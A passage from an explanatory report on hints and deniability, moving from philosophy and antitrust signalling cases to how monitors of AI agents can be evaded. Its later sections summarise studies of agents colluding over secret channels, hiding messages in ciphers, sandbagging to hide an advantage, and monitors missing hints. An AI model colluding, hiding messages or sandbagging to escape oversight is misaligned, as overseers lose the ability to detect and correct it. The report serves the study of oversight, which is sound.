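Berstler argues that some deniability comes from social norms rather than from gaps in the listener's evidence. Groups often have norms against acknowledging what all their members know, such as the holes in a colleague's sweater. A speaker can sometimes word a hint so that one of these norms stops the listener from answering it.

One such norm divides conversation into an official track, where everyone is courteous, and an unofficial one, where people may be as hostile as they like as long as they only hint. Berstler calls this two-tracking. Its crucial rule is that nobody may bring an unofficial insult into the official conversation. Lucy made her accusation by glaring at Michael while remarking that nobody would ever dream of breaching the meeting's confidentiality. If she had accused him openly, he could have said that he was hurt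 or asked her to explain herself. Because she only hinted, either response would break the rule, although he can hint back. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), Berstler compares such exchanges to a Cold War proxy battle, in which both sides attack while showing that they will go no further. She advises people on the receiving end to get better at replying in kind.

An open secret can protect someone who hints at it. Suppose everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may mention it or even admit that there is something they don't mention. When Mark asks a meeting how the staff could build better rapport, Alejandro mutters that the office "needs fewer extracurricular activities, not more." Mark can't call this unprofessional, because taking the remark as an insult would presuppose that his colleagues know about the affair. The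 norm of silence, which usually protects Mark, keeps him from objecting.

Formal rules can have the same effect. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), American perjury law has mostly not covered what a witness merely implies. A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. His answer was not perjury, even if a jury was sure he meant to imply that he had never had one.

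Berstler agrees with Dinges and Zakkou that untouchability isn't a form of deniability, because a listener's fear of losing a grant has no systematic connection with how the speaker words the hint. Her norms do have that connection, but she argues for them from hypotheses about how groups behave and doesn't measure how common they are. Some cases also fit more than one explanation. The estate agent's clients might not know what the agent meant, or they might know and live in a society that condemns people for pointing it out. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Andrés Soria Ruiz, Bianca Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa argue against knowledge-based theories in general, according to the abstract of a talk at IFILNOVA, a philosophy institute in Lisbon.

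### Common knowledge

In Berstler's cases, an open statement would change something even though everyone already understands the hint. One explanation is that it creates common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Lee and Pinker illustrate this with the story of the emperor's new clothes. When the boy shouted that the emperor was naked, he told the crowd nothing they couldn't already see, but now everyone knew that everyone else knew, and they could laugh at the emperor together.

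A hint may not create common knowledge, because a little doubt enters at every level of what each person knows about the other's knowledge. Suppose a woman declines a colleague's invitation to come up and see his etchings. She may be nearly sure that he was propositioning her, and he may be nearly sure that she turned him down. But she can wonder whether he took the hint, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed it. If, say, each step were 90% certain given the one before, these doubts would compound, and certainty would fall to 81% at the second level, 73% at the third and 66% at the fourth.

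Lee and Pinker measured this in the experiment that produced the 99% figure. They asked students how sure the officer would be that the driver meant a bribe, how sure the driver would be that the officer understood, and so on through several levels. Each later question had students treat the earlier levels as certain, and Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers together. Certainty stayed close to 100% for the open offer, but it fell with each level for every hint, and faster for the vaguer ones. These questions are confusing, which might lower anyone's estimates, but the students answered the same questions about the open offer without losing confidence.

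The driver and the officer will probably never meet again, but colleagues have to keep working together. Lee and Pinker suggest that people treat a relationship as unchanged until a challenge to it becomes common knowledge, so a hint lets both parties behave as if nothing had happened. The students in their study expected the two colleagues to resume their friendship more easily after a vaguer proposition.

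Nobody can hold an endless series of beliefs in mind, so people must recognise common knowledge in some other way. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people infer it from seeing something happen in the open. In the paper's first study, 60 people read stories, including one about two neighbours, Edward and Sally, and a car crash. In one version, the two saw the crash together. In another, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and said that Edward had seen it.

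Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held beliefs with more and more layers, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash." In the stories where both people witnessed the event together, average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself and 72.5% for a thought with six layers. De Freitas and colleagues also showed participants an incomprehensible sentence with 18 layers and asked whether the character had reason to believe it. After a public event, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when only one of the two knew that the other was aware of the event.

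The second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of the 57 participants accepted the very deep belief. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, only 17.5% did. That figure should have been zero, which suggests that people sometimes assume everyone knows what they know. De Freitas and Pinker, though experts, made this kind of mistake while designing the study. They gave one of their fictional characters an extra layer of knowledge, until Huang noticed.

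Both studies concern public events and neither tested hints, so the evidence that hints fail to create common knowledge still comes mainly from Lee and Pinker's small sample. If the finding is right, it also limits what conspirators can do with hints. De Freitas and colleagues describe two generals whose divisions will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. Neither can safely attack without common knowledge of the plan. Agents should likewise find it harder to arrange a scheme by hinting if it would fail badly unless they all acted together. Bribery avoids this problem because a corrupt officer can take a bribe without waiting for anyone else.

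### Do denials work on people?

Philosophers' accounts mostly concern what a listener is entitled to do. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, tested what people do in two preregistered online experiments. In one of their four stories, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he says he went to the laundry room. She later learns that he spent the afternoon with Sara. In some versions, Thelma then confronts him, and he says he only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine. The researchers also varied whether Tommy had a motive to mislead Thelma by making her either his girlfriend or his sister, who was happy for him to spend time with Sara.

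In the first experiment, 507 people rated on a six-point scale how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. A motive to mislead raised the odds of a harsher rating by a factor of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.91), while a denial had no significant effect. In the second experiment, 752 people judged what the speaker had meant. A denial made them more willing to accept the innocent meaning, and so did merely learning that the obvious meaning was false. The speaker's motive made no significant difference to these judgments.

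So a denial changed what people said the speaker meant, but there was no sign that they blamed the speaker less. Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that people hold speakers responsible for the beliefs they cause, whatever the speakers claim to have intended. They also suspect that their questions didn't separate different reactions. A participant might privately think Tommy was lying and still choose the innocent meaning, because nobody can win an argument with him about his own intentions.

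The result for blame is less certain than it looks, because the factor of 1.86 applies only to stories without a denial. In stories with a denial, the effect of a motive in the same model is a factor of only about 1.12. The difference between the two isn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether denials weaken the effect of a motive.

These findings don't fit any of the philosophical accounts neatly. The change in interpretation seems to support Dinges and Zakkou, who think a denial can alter what the listener knows. But Tommy's denial came with a new story about the washing machine, and Peet accepts that new stories can matter. The steady level of blame suggests that ordinary people don't wait to know what a speaker intended before blaming him, although that doesn't show that they are right. The stories are also about misleading someone, and a misled listener has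 a grievance even if the speaker was only careless. Nobody would blame Bassa in the same way for carelessly offering a bribe.

A concrete alternative explanation can make a denial more believable. *Is cryptographic deniability sufficient?* (2023) reports an experiment on a different kind of denial, in which someone denies having written a message at all. In a courtroom setting, a bare denial didn't convince participants. They were much more likely to believe it if they had access to a tool for forging screenshots, or had merely heard that one existed. This fits Peet's idea that an innocent explanation protects the speaker only if the listener regards it as a real possibility.

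### Which of these barriers binds a monitor?

The lack of knowledge matters to a monitor whose job is to accuse. But most of a monitor's options fall short of accusation, and Peet says that a high probability is enough for many other responses. If you had strong statistical evidence that your neighbour was a serial killer, you wouldn't let him babysit or give him your spare key, even though you didn't know that he was one. The officer who can't fairly arrest Bassa can still warn him about the law on bribery. Similarly, a monitor can delay a message, ask for a second review or withhold a permission without concluding that the agent is guilty. How probable misconduct has to be before the monitor takes one of these steps depends on the step's drawbacks.

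A listener can sometimes respond to a possible hint as if it were innocent, which does almost no harm to an innocent speaker. The officer can tell Bassa how to pay his fine and hand him the ticket. This helps him if he only wanted to pay the fine and thwarts him if he was offering a bribe, and she doesn't have to decide which he meant. Similarly, when one agent's request to another might be a proposal to skip a safety check, an overseer can reply that the check is still required and make sure it happens.

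A listener can also remove some of the doubt by following up. In one of Peet's examples, Lynn and Ron are hiking to a campsite, and Lynn says they are "still some distance" away. Ron can't know that she means several miles, since she might only mean that the campsite isn't around the next bend. But if he suggests saving water and she agrees, he can fairly hold her to the longer distance. A monitor may similarly be able to narrow the possibilities by asking an agent what it meant or watching what it does next.

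The social norms that make people reluctant to accuse someone over a hint may also influence a monitor built on a language model, even though it has no friendship to protect and shouldn't be bound by them. The model learned from text written by people who follow these norms, and its developers may have trained it further to be courteous and give others the benefit of the doubt. This influence is a conjecture, although in at least one test a model acting as overseer recognised hints and still sanctioned them less than open proposals.

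The monitor's instructions can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer asks a monitor whether an agent has proposed misconduct and accepts only yes or no. If the monitor applies human standards of accusation, it could be 99% sure that a message is an illicit hint and still answer no because it can't rule out the innocent reading. The developer would get the same answer for a harmless status report. The developer could tell the two messages apart by asking for a probability and deciding separately what to do about it.

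People who receive the monitor's reports still face all of these pressures. A manager who needs an agent's work by Friday has a reason to accept a weak excuse, which makes the agent untouchable in Dinges and Zakkou's sense. Team members may each suspect an agent and say nothing because none of them knows that the others suspect it too. A warning on a record that all team members can see, and know the others can see, would make the suspicion common knowledge without anyone having to raise it first.

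## How have regulators dealt with hints between competitors?

Competition authorities often face companies that understand each other but have an innocent explanation for their behavior. Competitors are not allowed to agree on prices, but they do publish them, and a published price can signal to a rival as well as inform customers. In the 1990s the US government sued airlines and mobile-phone companies for negotiating with each other through data that the whole industry could read. It settled both sets of lawsuits without a trial, and both episodes led to new limits on what the companies could put into that data.

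### Fares that nobody could buy

In the late 1980s, nearly every U.S. airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large carriers owned. ATP passed them on to travel agents' booking systems and to the other airlines. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, the future day it would go on sale, or a last ticket date, the day it would end. The dates appeared in footnotes with labels such as "A" or "32".

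The dates look like a courtesy to customers. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how, in the government's view, eight airlines used them to bargain:

1. An airline filed higher fares on certain routes, with a first ticket date in the future.
2. A rival that agreed filed the same increases with the same date. A rival that disagreed filed different ones as a counterproposal.
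3. The airlines postponed the date while they negotiated. They sometimes filed cheap fares on routes that mattered to a holdout.
4. Once all the significant carriers had filed the same increases for the same date, fares rose together.

Nobody could buy the higher fares before the last step, so proposing them cost nothing.

The airlines allegedly removed discounts in a similar way. In April 1989, American offered cheap fares on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered them on all of its own flights on the route. American then filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote label and expiry date as its Dallas–Chicago fares. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, American withdrew the Atlanta fares, and many travellers paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas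 and Chicago.

To show that the dates were messages to rivals, the government used the records to test the innocent explanation that airlines published them to warn customers. Dates meant for customers should have been reliable, but 54% were wrong. Travel agents couldn't see the footnote labels, while the airlines ran programs every day to sort rivals' filings by date and label.

The government identified more than fifty agreements. Its economist estimated that just one cost travellers at least $11 million in 29 of the roughly 400 markets it affected. MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994) gives the government's figure for the whole system as more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992. No court tested these numbers. The airlines settled without admitting anything, and American maintained that its practices were legal.

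The settlement barred the airlines for ten years from publishing fares that weren't yet on sale, or footnote labels that carried no information. They could still advertise the end date of a sale to the public. They could also say that rising costs would push fares up, as long as they gave no dates, amounts or routes.

American asked the Department of Justice whether it could still raise fares on a Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if rivals hadn't matched it. The Department replied that it could, even if this became a regular pattern, because the airline would risk losing sales for at least a day. So airlines could go on signalling through fares, but only by putting sales at risk. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Amalia Miller (2010) found that fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, which suggests that the airlines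 adapted.

### Bids with a market number at the end

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 mobile-phone licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets, in an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidding on all the licences stayed open until a round passed with no new bids, and everyone could see who had bid what. Bids were in whole dollars, so the last three digits of a million-dollar bid cost almost nothing, and some companies used them to identify a market by its number.

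Mercury PCS and High Plains Wireless both wanted a licence for Lubbock, Texas, in an FCC auction. Mercury bid $1,375,013 for it, ending the bid with 013, the market number of Amarillo, where High Plains also wanted a licence. When High Plains bid for Lubbock again, Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending with Lubbock's number, 264. High Plains understood that Mercury would drive up the price in Amarillo unless High Plains gave up Lubbock. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock and complained to the FCC.

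The Mercury executive in charge of bidding admitted that the digits in its bids were threats, but the company defended them as mere "gamesmanship" (RCR Wireless, *Mercury to fight $650,000 fine from FCC in bid-signaling case*). The FCC fined Mercury but later withdrew the fine, because its rule against disclosing bidding strategies had not given bidders fair notice that it covered the bids themselves. Chief Judge Ginsburg upheld that decision in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), although he thought the rule probably did prohibit what Mercury had done. The FCC had worried that bidders might use the auction to enforce deals made elsewhere, and had not foreseen that they could make deals through the bids.

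The Department of Justice sued Mercury and two other bidders under the general antitrust law. *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (Department of Justice, 1998) explains why the digits mattered. A company might bid on a licence because it wanted the licence, because the price looked low, because the auction rules required it to stay active, or because it wanted to warn a rival off another licence. The rival could not tell which reason lay behind an ordinary bid, but the digits made the warning clear. They also removed most of the sender's deniability, since they had no other use.

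According to the government, NextWave took Omnipoint's hint and stopped bidding for Toledo, Ohio, although it was willing to pay more than Omnipoint's winning bid. All three defendants settled without admitting guilt and promised not to put market numbers in future bids. The government didn't seek damages from Omnipoint because it judged a trial too costly and risky.

### Did the signals lower prices?

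Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for retaliation, whether or not the bids contained market numbers. The two economists had advised the government on the case. They used a program to find cases where a company bid in a market it had ignored for ten rounds, against a rival that had just outbid it elsewhere. The program flagged 559 bids after round 40. The economists reviewed these and identified 37 bouts of signalling, some involving many bids, but they warn that even these might be coincidences.

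Bidders who signalled with market numbers won the licence in 12 of 23 contests, and those who signalled without them won in 7 of 14. Including the numbers therefore seems to have helped little, but the sample is small, and the economists left out bids without market numbers that failed once and were never repeated, as well as some that worked immediately.

The effect on prices is harder to establish. In an auction that raised over $2 billion, the licences that companies won by signalling sold for a total of only about $12 million to $18 million less than a statistical model predicted. But companies had most reason to signal when a rival was already pushing up a licence's price, so those licences were unlikely to sell at low prices. A threat can also keep rivals from bidding on other licences without ever being carried out there.

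Cramton and Schwartz therefore also compared bidders. Six of the 153 bidders regularly signalled, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. After adjusting for differences between markets, they paid about $3.06 per person covered on two of the three frequency blocks, compared with $4.41 for other bidders. The gap was smaller on the third block, where competition was stronger. The lower prices are consistent with a large indirect effect of signalling, but companies shrewd enough to signal may also have been better at finding bargains.

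### When do matching prices prove an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't ban high prices or watching a rival's prices. Two petrol stations on the same corner can charge identical prices for years because each can read the other's sign, and a court could hardly order them to ignore it. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint that alleges only parallel conduct fails at the first stage of a lawsuit.

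Courts therefore look for additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. One is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals had promised to do the same. NextWave's retreat from Toledo fits if the government was right about what NextWave would have paid. Records of communication between rivals and a motive to conspire are also plus factors. Motive is weak evidence on its own, since any company with only a few competitors would gain from higher prices.

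Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), conduct that is as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy can't support a finding of conspiracy on its own. Such conduct doesn't help a court tell which of the two occurred. The Court also worried that companies might stop cutting prices if they feared being falsely accused.

If a rival ignores or refuses an invitation to fix prices, there is no agreement to punish under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called the head of Braniff, who recorded the conversation, and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20%. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* records that the government sued American and Crandall in 1983 under Section 2 of the Act, which also covers attempts to monopolise. An appeals court let the case proceed because the two airlines together dominated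 Dallas–Fort Worth airport, a condition that few pairs of competitors would meet.

The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to act against unfair methods of competition, which it used in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets. Valassis had described its plan for ending a price war on a conference call with investment analysts, knowing that its only competitor would be listening. The Commission didn't have to show that the competitor had agreed to the plan.

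European Union law bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Dyestuffs* case (1972), the Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without making an actual agreement. If a company receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market, European courts presume that it used them.

*Eturas* (2016) concerned a Lithuanian booking system whose administrator messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it objected publicly, reported the message or had other evidence to rebut the presumption. But a court couldn't assume that an agency had read the message merely because the system had sent it.

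Even in Europe, companies that signal in public have some legal protection. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct is proof of coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. It also found that the producers' advance price announcements to customers did not by themselves break the law.

### Punishing the speaker or narrowing the channel

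To punish a company for a hint, an authority has to prove that the hint produced an agreement or show that a special rule covers invitations to collude. It needs less evidence to restrict what companies can send through a channel. The complaint against the airlines included a separate claim that the ATP system made coordination easier than it needed to be, regardless of what the airlines had agreed on particular fares. For that claim, the government mainly had to show that the ticket dates helped the airlines coordinate and did little for travellers.

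The FCC changed its auction software to introduce click-box bidding, in which bidders choose from a short menu of amounts instead of typing their own (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). Bidders could no longer spell out a market number in the digits of a bid. Honest bidders lost little, and the menu also prevented them from accidentally adding zeros to their bids, as some had under the old system.

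Retaliation continued even under click-box bidding. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately took Hawaii back and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had never bid before. The location and timing of these bids made T-Mobile's meaning clear. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

In 2008 the FCC went further and hid bidders' identities until the auction ended, which made it harder for bidders to know which rival to punish. It also hurt honest bidders. MetroPCS objected that smaller carriers like itself needed to see who else was bidding in order to reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient.

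| Change | What it removed | What companies could still do | Legitimate use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline settlement | Fares not yet on sale, empty footnote labels | Raise real fares and wait to see who follows | Precise advance notice of fare changes |
| Click-box bidding | Market numbers in bids | Retaliate in a rival's markets | Freedom to choose an exact amount |
| Anonymous bidding | Names of bidders during the auction | Bid without knowing who the rival is | Information about who else values a licence |

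Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held between 1995 and 2008 and concluded that the rule changes seemed to limit tacit collusion. They acknowledge that the licences and the industry also changed over that period, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Their result is still more encouraging than Miller's finding about air fares, possibly because the FCC designed the whole auction and could keep changing it, while the airlines still had to publish prices that their rivals could see.

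Harsher punishment might have worked better. The three bidders settled without fines, although publicity may have done some damage. RCR Wireless' *Carriers say DOJ consent decrees overpublicized lawsuit filings* reports that Omnipoint's shares fell from $11 to $7.81 around the time of the announcement. Omnipoint released its quarterly results within minutes of the announcement, so the lawsuit may not have caused the drop.

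### Pricing software

Competitors that use the same pricing software may not need to signal to each other. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data about their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. A settlement proposed in November 2025 also restricts the channel through which competitors' information passes. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and the company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. RealPage must also redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

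Using the same software isn't enough to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing program. The guests who sued hadn't alleged that the program shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

California has made such lawsuits easier to start. A state law that took effect in January 2026 bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also says that a complaint under the state's antitrust act needs to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Defendants can still win later with an innocent explanation, but they are less likely to get the case dismissed before the plaintiffs can obtain internal documents.

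None of these rules is easy to apply to separate programs that learn to keep prices high without sharing data or messages, as some have done in experiments. Without communication, it is hard to say what the agreement would be.

### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

An overseer of AI agents often has better evidence than the Department of Justice had. Government lawyers had to obtain the Delta employee's note about retaliation from the airline's files. A developer that runs all of the agents in a system can record every message, tool call and file they exchange, along with any written reasoning. The record has gaps if agents can reach channels the developer doesn't log, or if some of the agents belong to another company. Even a complete record doesn't make ambiguous messages clear, as the spectrum auction shows, where every bid was public.

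The developer can also rerun the agents from just before a suspicious message, replace the message with a plain one that contains the same task information, and see whether the recipient behaves differently. This would need many runs, because models' behaviour varies between runs. A difference would show that the wording affected the recipient, though not that the sender intended it to. The test is still more direct than most plus factors, which judges use because they can't observe what would have happened without the communication. Nobody could repeat the auction, for example, to find out whether NextWave would have kept bidding for Toledo if Omnipoint's bids had ended in different digits.

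Fair notice also matters less for AI agents. The FCC couldn't fairly fine Mercury under a rule whose meaning it hadn't settled, but a developer can block an agent's message before writing a rule against it. The developer can also restrict agents to fixed message formats without negotiating a settlement, although the T-Mobile example suggests that agents could still signal through their actions.

The comparison between companies and AI agents is weakest for fines. Fines deter companies because companies want to keep their money, but an AI agent may have no money and no stake in its own future. Developers can train a model to stop sending the hints they catch, but the training may also teach it to send hints they miss. A fine makes more sense for the company that builds or runs the agent, since that company can change the agent's training, limit its access or switch it off.

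## What have tests of hidden messages and collusion between AI systems shown?

Researchers have tested AI agents in situations where they would benefit from colluding. Most of these tests look for hidden codes, for agents that work together against their group's interests, or for matching behaviour that needs no messages, but few look for hints.

| What the test measures | What counts as a positive result | What it can show about implicature |
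|---|---|---|
| A hidden code | A message helps a reader who has the key more than one who doesn't | Little, because a hint needs no key |
| An agreement to act together | Some agents gain at the others' expense, or discuss doing so | That agents colluded, but not whether they needed hints to do it |
| Matched behaviour | Agents make compatible choices without exchanging messages | How much agents can arrange with no hints at all |

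### What is a message worth to someone who can decode it?

The traditional way to detect steganography is to compare a suspicious text with ordinary texts of the same kind and look for statistical differences. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this works badly for language models because nobody can be sure which of a model's texts are free of hidden messages and therefore safe to compare against, and because some codes leave no statistical trace.

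They look instead at what a message does for its readers. People hide messages in order to achieve something, so a hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. Their test involves a receiver, which may know the code, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor chooses a task with known answers and then takes four steps:

1. Score both models on the task without the message.
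2. Score them again with the message.
3. Subtract each model's first score from its second, to find how much the message helped it.
4. Subtract the sentinel's improvement from the receiver's.

If *U* is the best average score a model can reach and *I* is its improvement, then:

*I* = *U*(task and message) − *U*(task alone)

steganographic gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by *I*(receiver), and its maximum is 1. When the message helps the receiver more than the sentinel, the normalised gap is the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel can't get.

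In an invented example, one agent leaves another a note about a program with a fault in one of four files. Without the note, the receiver and the sentinel can only guess, and each finds the fault 25% of the time. With it, the receiver finds the fault 85% of the time and the sentinel 40%. The note raises the receiver's success rate by 60 percentage points and the sentinel's by 15, so the gap is 45 points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

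Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created deliberately. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of the codewords, 0.29 when it had learned half of them, and about zero when the same model played both parts. The gap also shrank when a sentinel was allowed to reason for longer, because the sentinel worked out more of the code.

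An auditor can miss hidden remarks if it asks only about other content in a text. In another experiment, the researchers used a cipher that scrambles letters but leaves digits alone. When the task was to solve the maths problem discussed in a text, the gap stayed near zero because the sentinel could still read the numbers. The gap rose sharply as the researchers scrambled more words when the task was instead to say whether the text contained remarks about being in a test.

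The measure also misses messages whose effects appear only after the test ends. A receiver that suspects a test could hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose.

### Would a hint register?

A hint usually won't produce a gap if the sentinel reads competently and has the right background. Suppose the note about the faulty program says only that the billing file is "best read on an empty stomach." The sentinel can interpret that as easily as the receiver can. If both then find the fault 85% of the time, the gap is zero, even though the note never mentions a fault.

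Anwar and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to this. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its own summary. They rigged the data so that English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Training rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality.

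The sentinel, an untrained copy of the model, and the trained model both predicted the loan decisions correctly from the summaries about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summaries carried the decision openly, in their tone. Tone isn't quite the same as implicature, but the measure would also miss a hint, because the untrained copy could understand it too. They also note that in an earlier, similar experiment, a model started with tone and switched to a private code after much longer training.

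A hint can produce a gap if the sentinel lacks context that the receiver has, such as an earlier conversation. An auditor could then give the sentinel the transcript and repeat the test. If the gap disappears, the message depended on shared background. If the gap remains, a code is more likely, although the sentinel may just be the weaker model. Anwar and colleagues suggest checking for that by trying several sentinels of different ability.

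A gap can also arise because the sentinel refuses to decode a message. In a test with ciphered text, sentinels built on GPT-5 recovered less than those built on the older GPT-4.1, which was also the receiver's model. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them read each other, or that the newer model's guardrails may be stricter. If guardrails are the explanation, the GPT-5 sentinels could have decoded more of the text but refused to.

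For hints, the sentinel's own improvement is more informative than the gap. If a chatty message about lunch helps a sentinel predict which safety check the recipient will skip, the message carries information about that choice. The auditor would still have to think to ask about safety checks, and the improvement wouldn't prove that the sender intended the hint.

### Do agents collude when they get a private channel?

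*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in agents' actions as well as their messages. The tests use cooperative jobs such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tickets and scheduling meetings. The agents discuss the job, and then each chooses an action. In the control version, they all share one public channel. In the main test, two of them also get a secret channel, but no instruction to use it for anything improper.

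Nakamura and colleagues measure actions by regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. Separately, GPT-5.4 scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers ran this test on 19 models, and repeated it with pairs instructed to maximise their joint reward.

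| Change from the control version | Pair without instructions | Pair told to maximise its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues say that most of the models showed a propensity to collude without instructions. The count of 11 is weak support for this because it includes any rise above zero. If the secret channel had no effect, about half of the models should still show a rise by chance. Nineteen coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the result for instructed pairs is much harder to explain as chance.

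The secret channel also gives the pair more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of extra communication from that of secrecy. Two honest agents with a private channel might coordinate better than the rest of the team without meaning any harm. In a pair without instructions, one agent claims a poster-making task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take something else to avoid duplicating work. An instructed agent proposes nudging the others towards the posters so that the pair can avoid the heavy work.

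Both messages are explicit. The agents had a private channel with no enforcer, and Pinker's model predicts that speakers in that position will say what they mean. So the experiment can show whether agents collude when they can talk freely, but not whether they would hint if someone were listening.

Judging collusion from text alone can be misleading. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the change in collusion score correlated weakly and negatively with the change in coalition advantage (−0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them). With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Writing style may also have affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its score didn't change, while models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were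 wordier and less direct.

In further experiments, agents instructed to collude tried to influence the other agents. Their most reliable tactic was to present a bad choice as being in the listener's interest. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders all went for the same attractive task and got in each other's way. In the hospital test, colluders did better if one of them controlled the shared supplies. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

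Instructing agents to collude makes the experiment easier to run, but it can make a detector seem better at detecting collusion than it is. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its text, could identify the colluders exactly on one benchmark, mostly because they detected which agents had received the instruction.

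### Matching prices and meeting places

Pricing programs can reach a collusive result without any channel for messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), simple learning programs competing in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival retaliated with cuts of its own, and prices then gradually recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could affect how high the prices were.

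Calvano's programs could not use language, so they had no way to exchange hints. Each one only learned how its rival's prices responded to its own. An overseer who removes every suspicious message therefore cannot assume that collusion has been removed too. The programs' retaliation is better evidence of collusion than their high prices, and an overseer can look for it without reading any messages, much as Cramton and Schwartz did in the spectrum auction.

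Copies of one language model have another way to coordinate without messages, because they tend to make the same choices. *More than Independent* (2026) tests this with a quiz. Each of four copies has to answer four questions, but its private notes contain only two of the answers. The copies can write on a shared wiki, but nobody tells them which page to use. They can still choose the same page, because the model and its instructions make some page titles stand out.

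The copies can agree on a meeting place without communicating, but they have to send a message to pass on an answer. An overseer who can read the wiki can therefore see that message, even though there is no record of an agreement to meet. *More than Independent* also found that copies colluded more often when the wiki already contained examples of collusion. Deleting such posts promptly might therefore reduce collusion, even if the recipients have already read them.

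### Vague answers in a game of deception

In the game *Among Us*, most players are crewmates, who try to complete tasks while a few impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version with Llama 3.2 playing every role, then used Gemini to label the players' statements.

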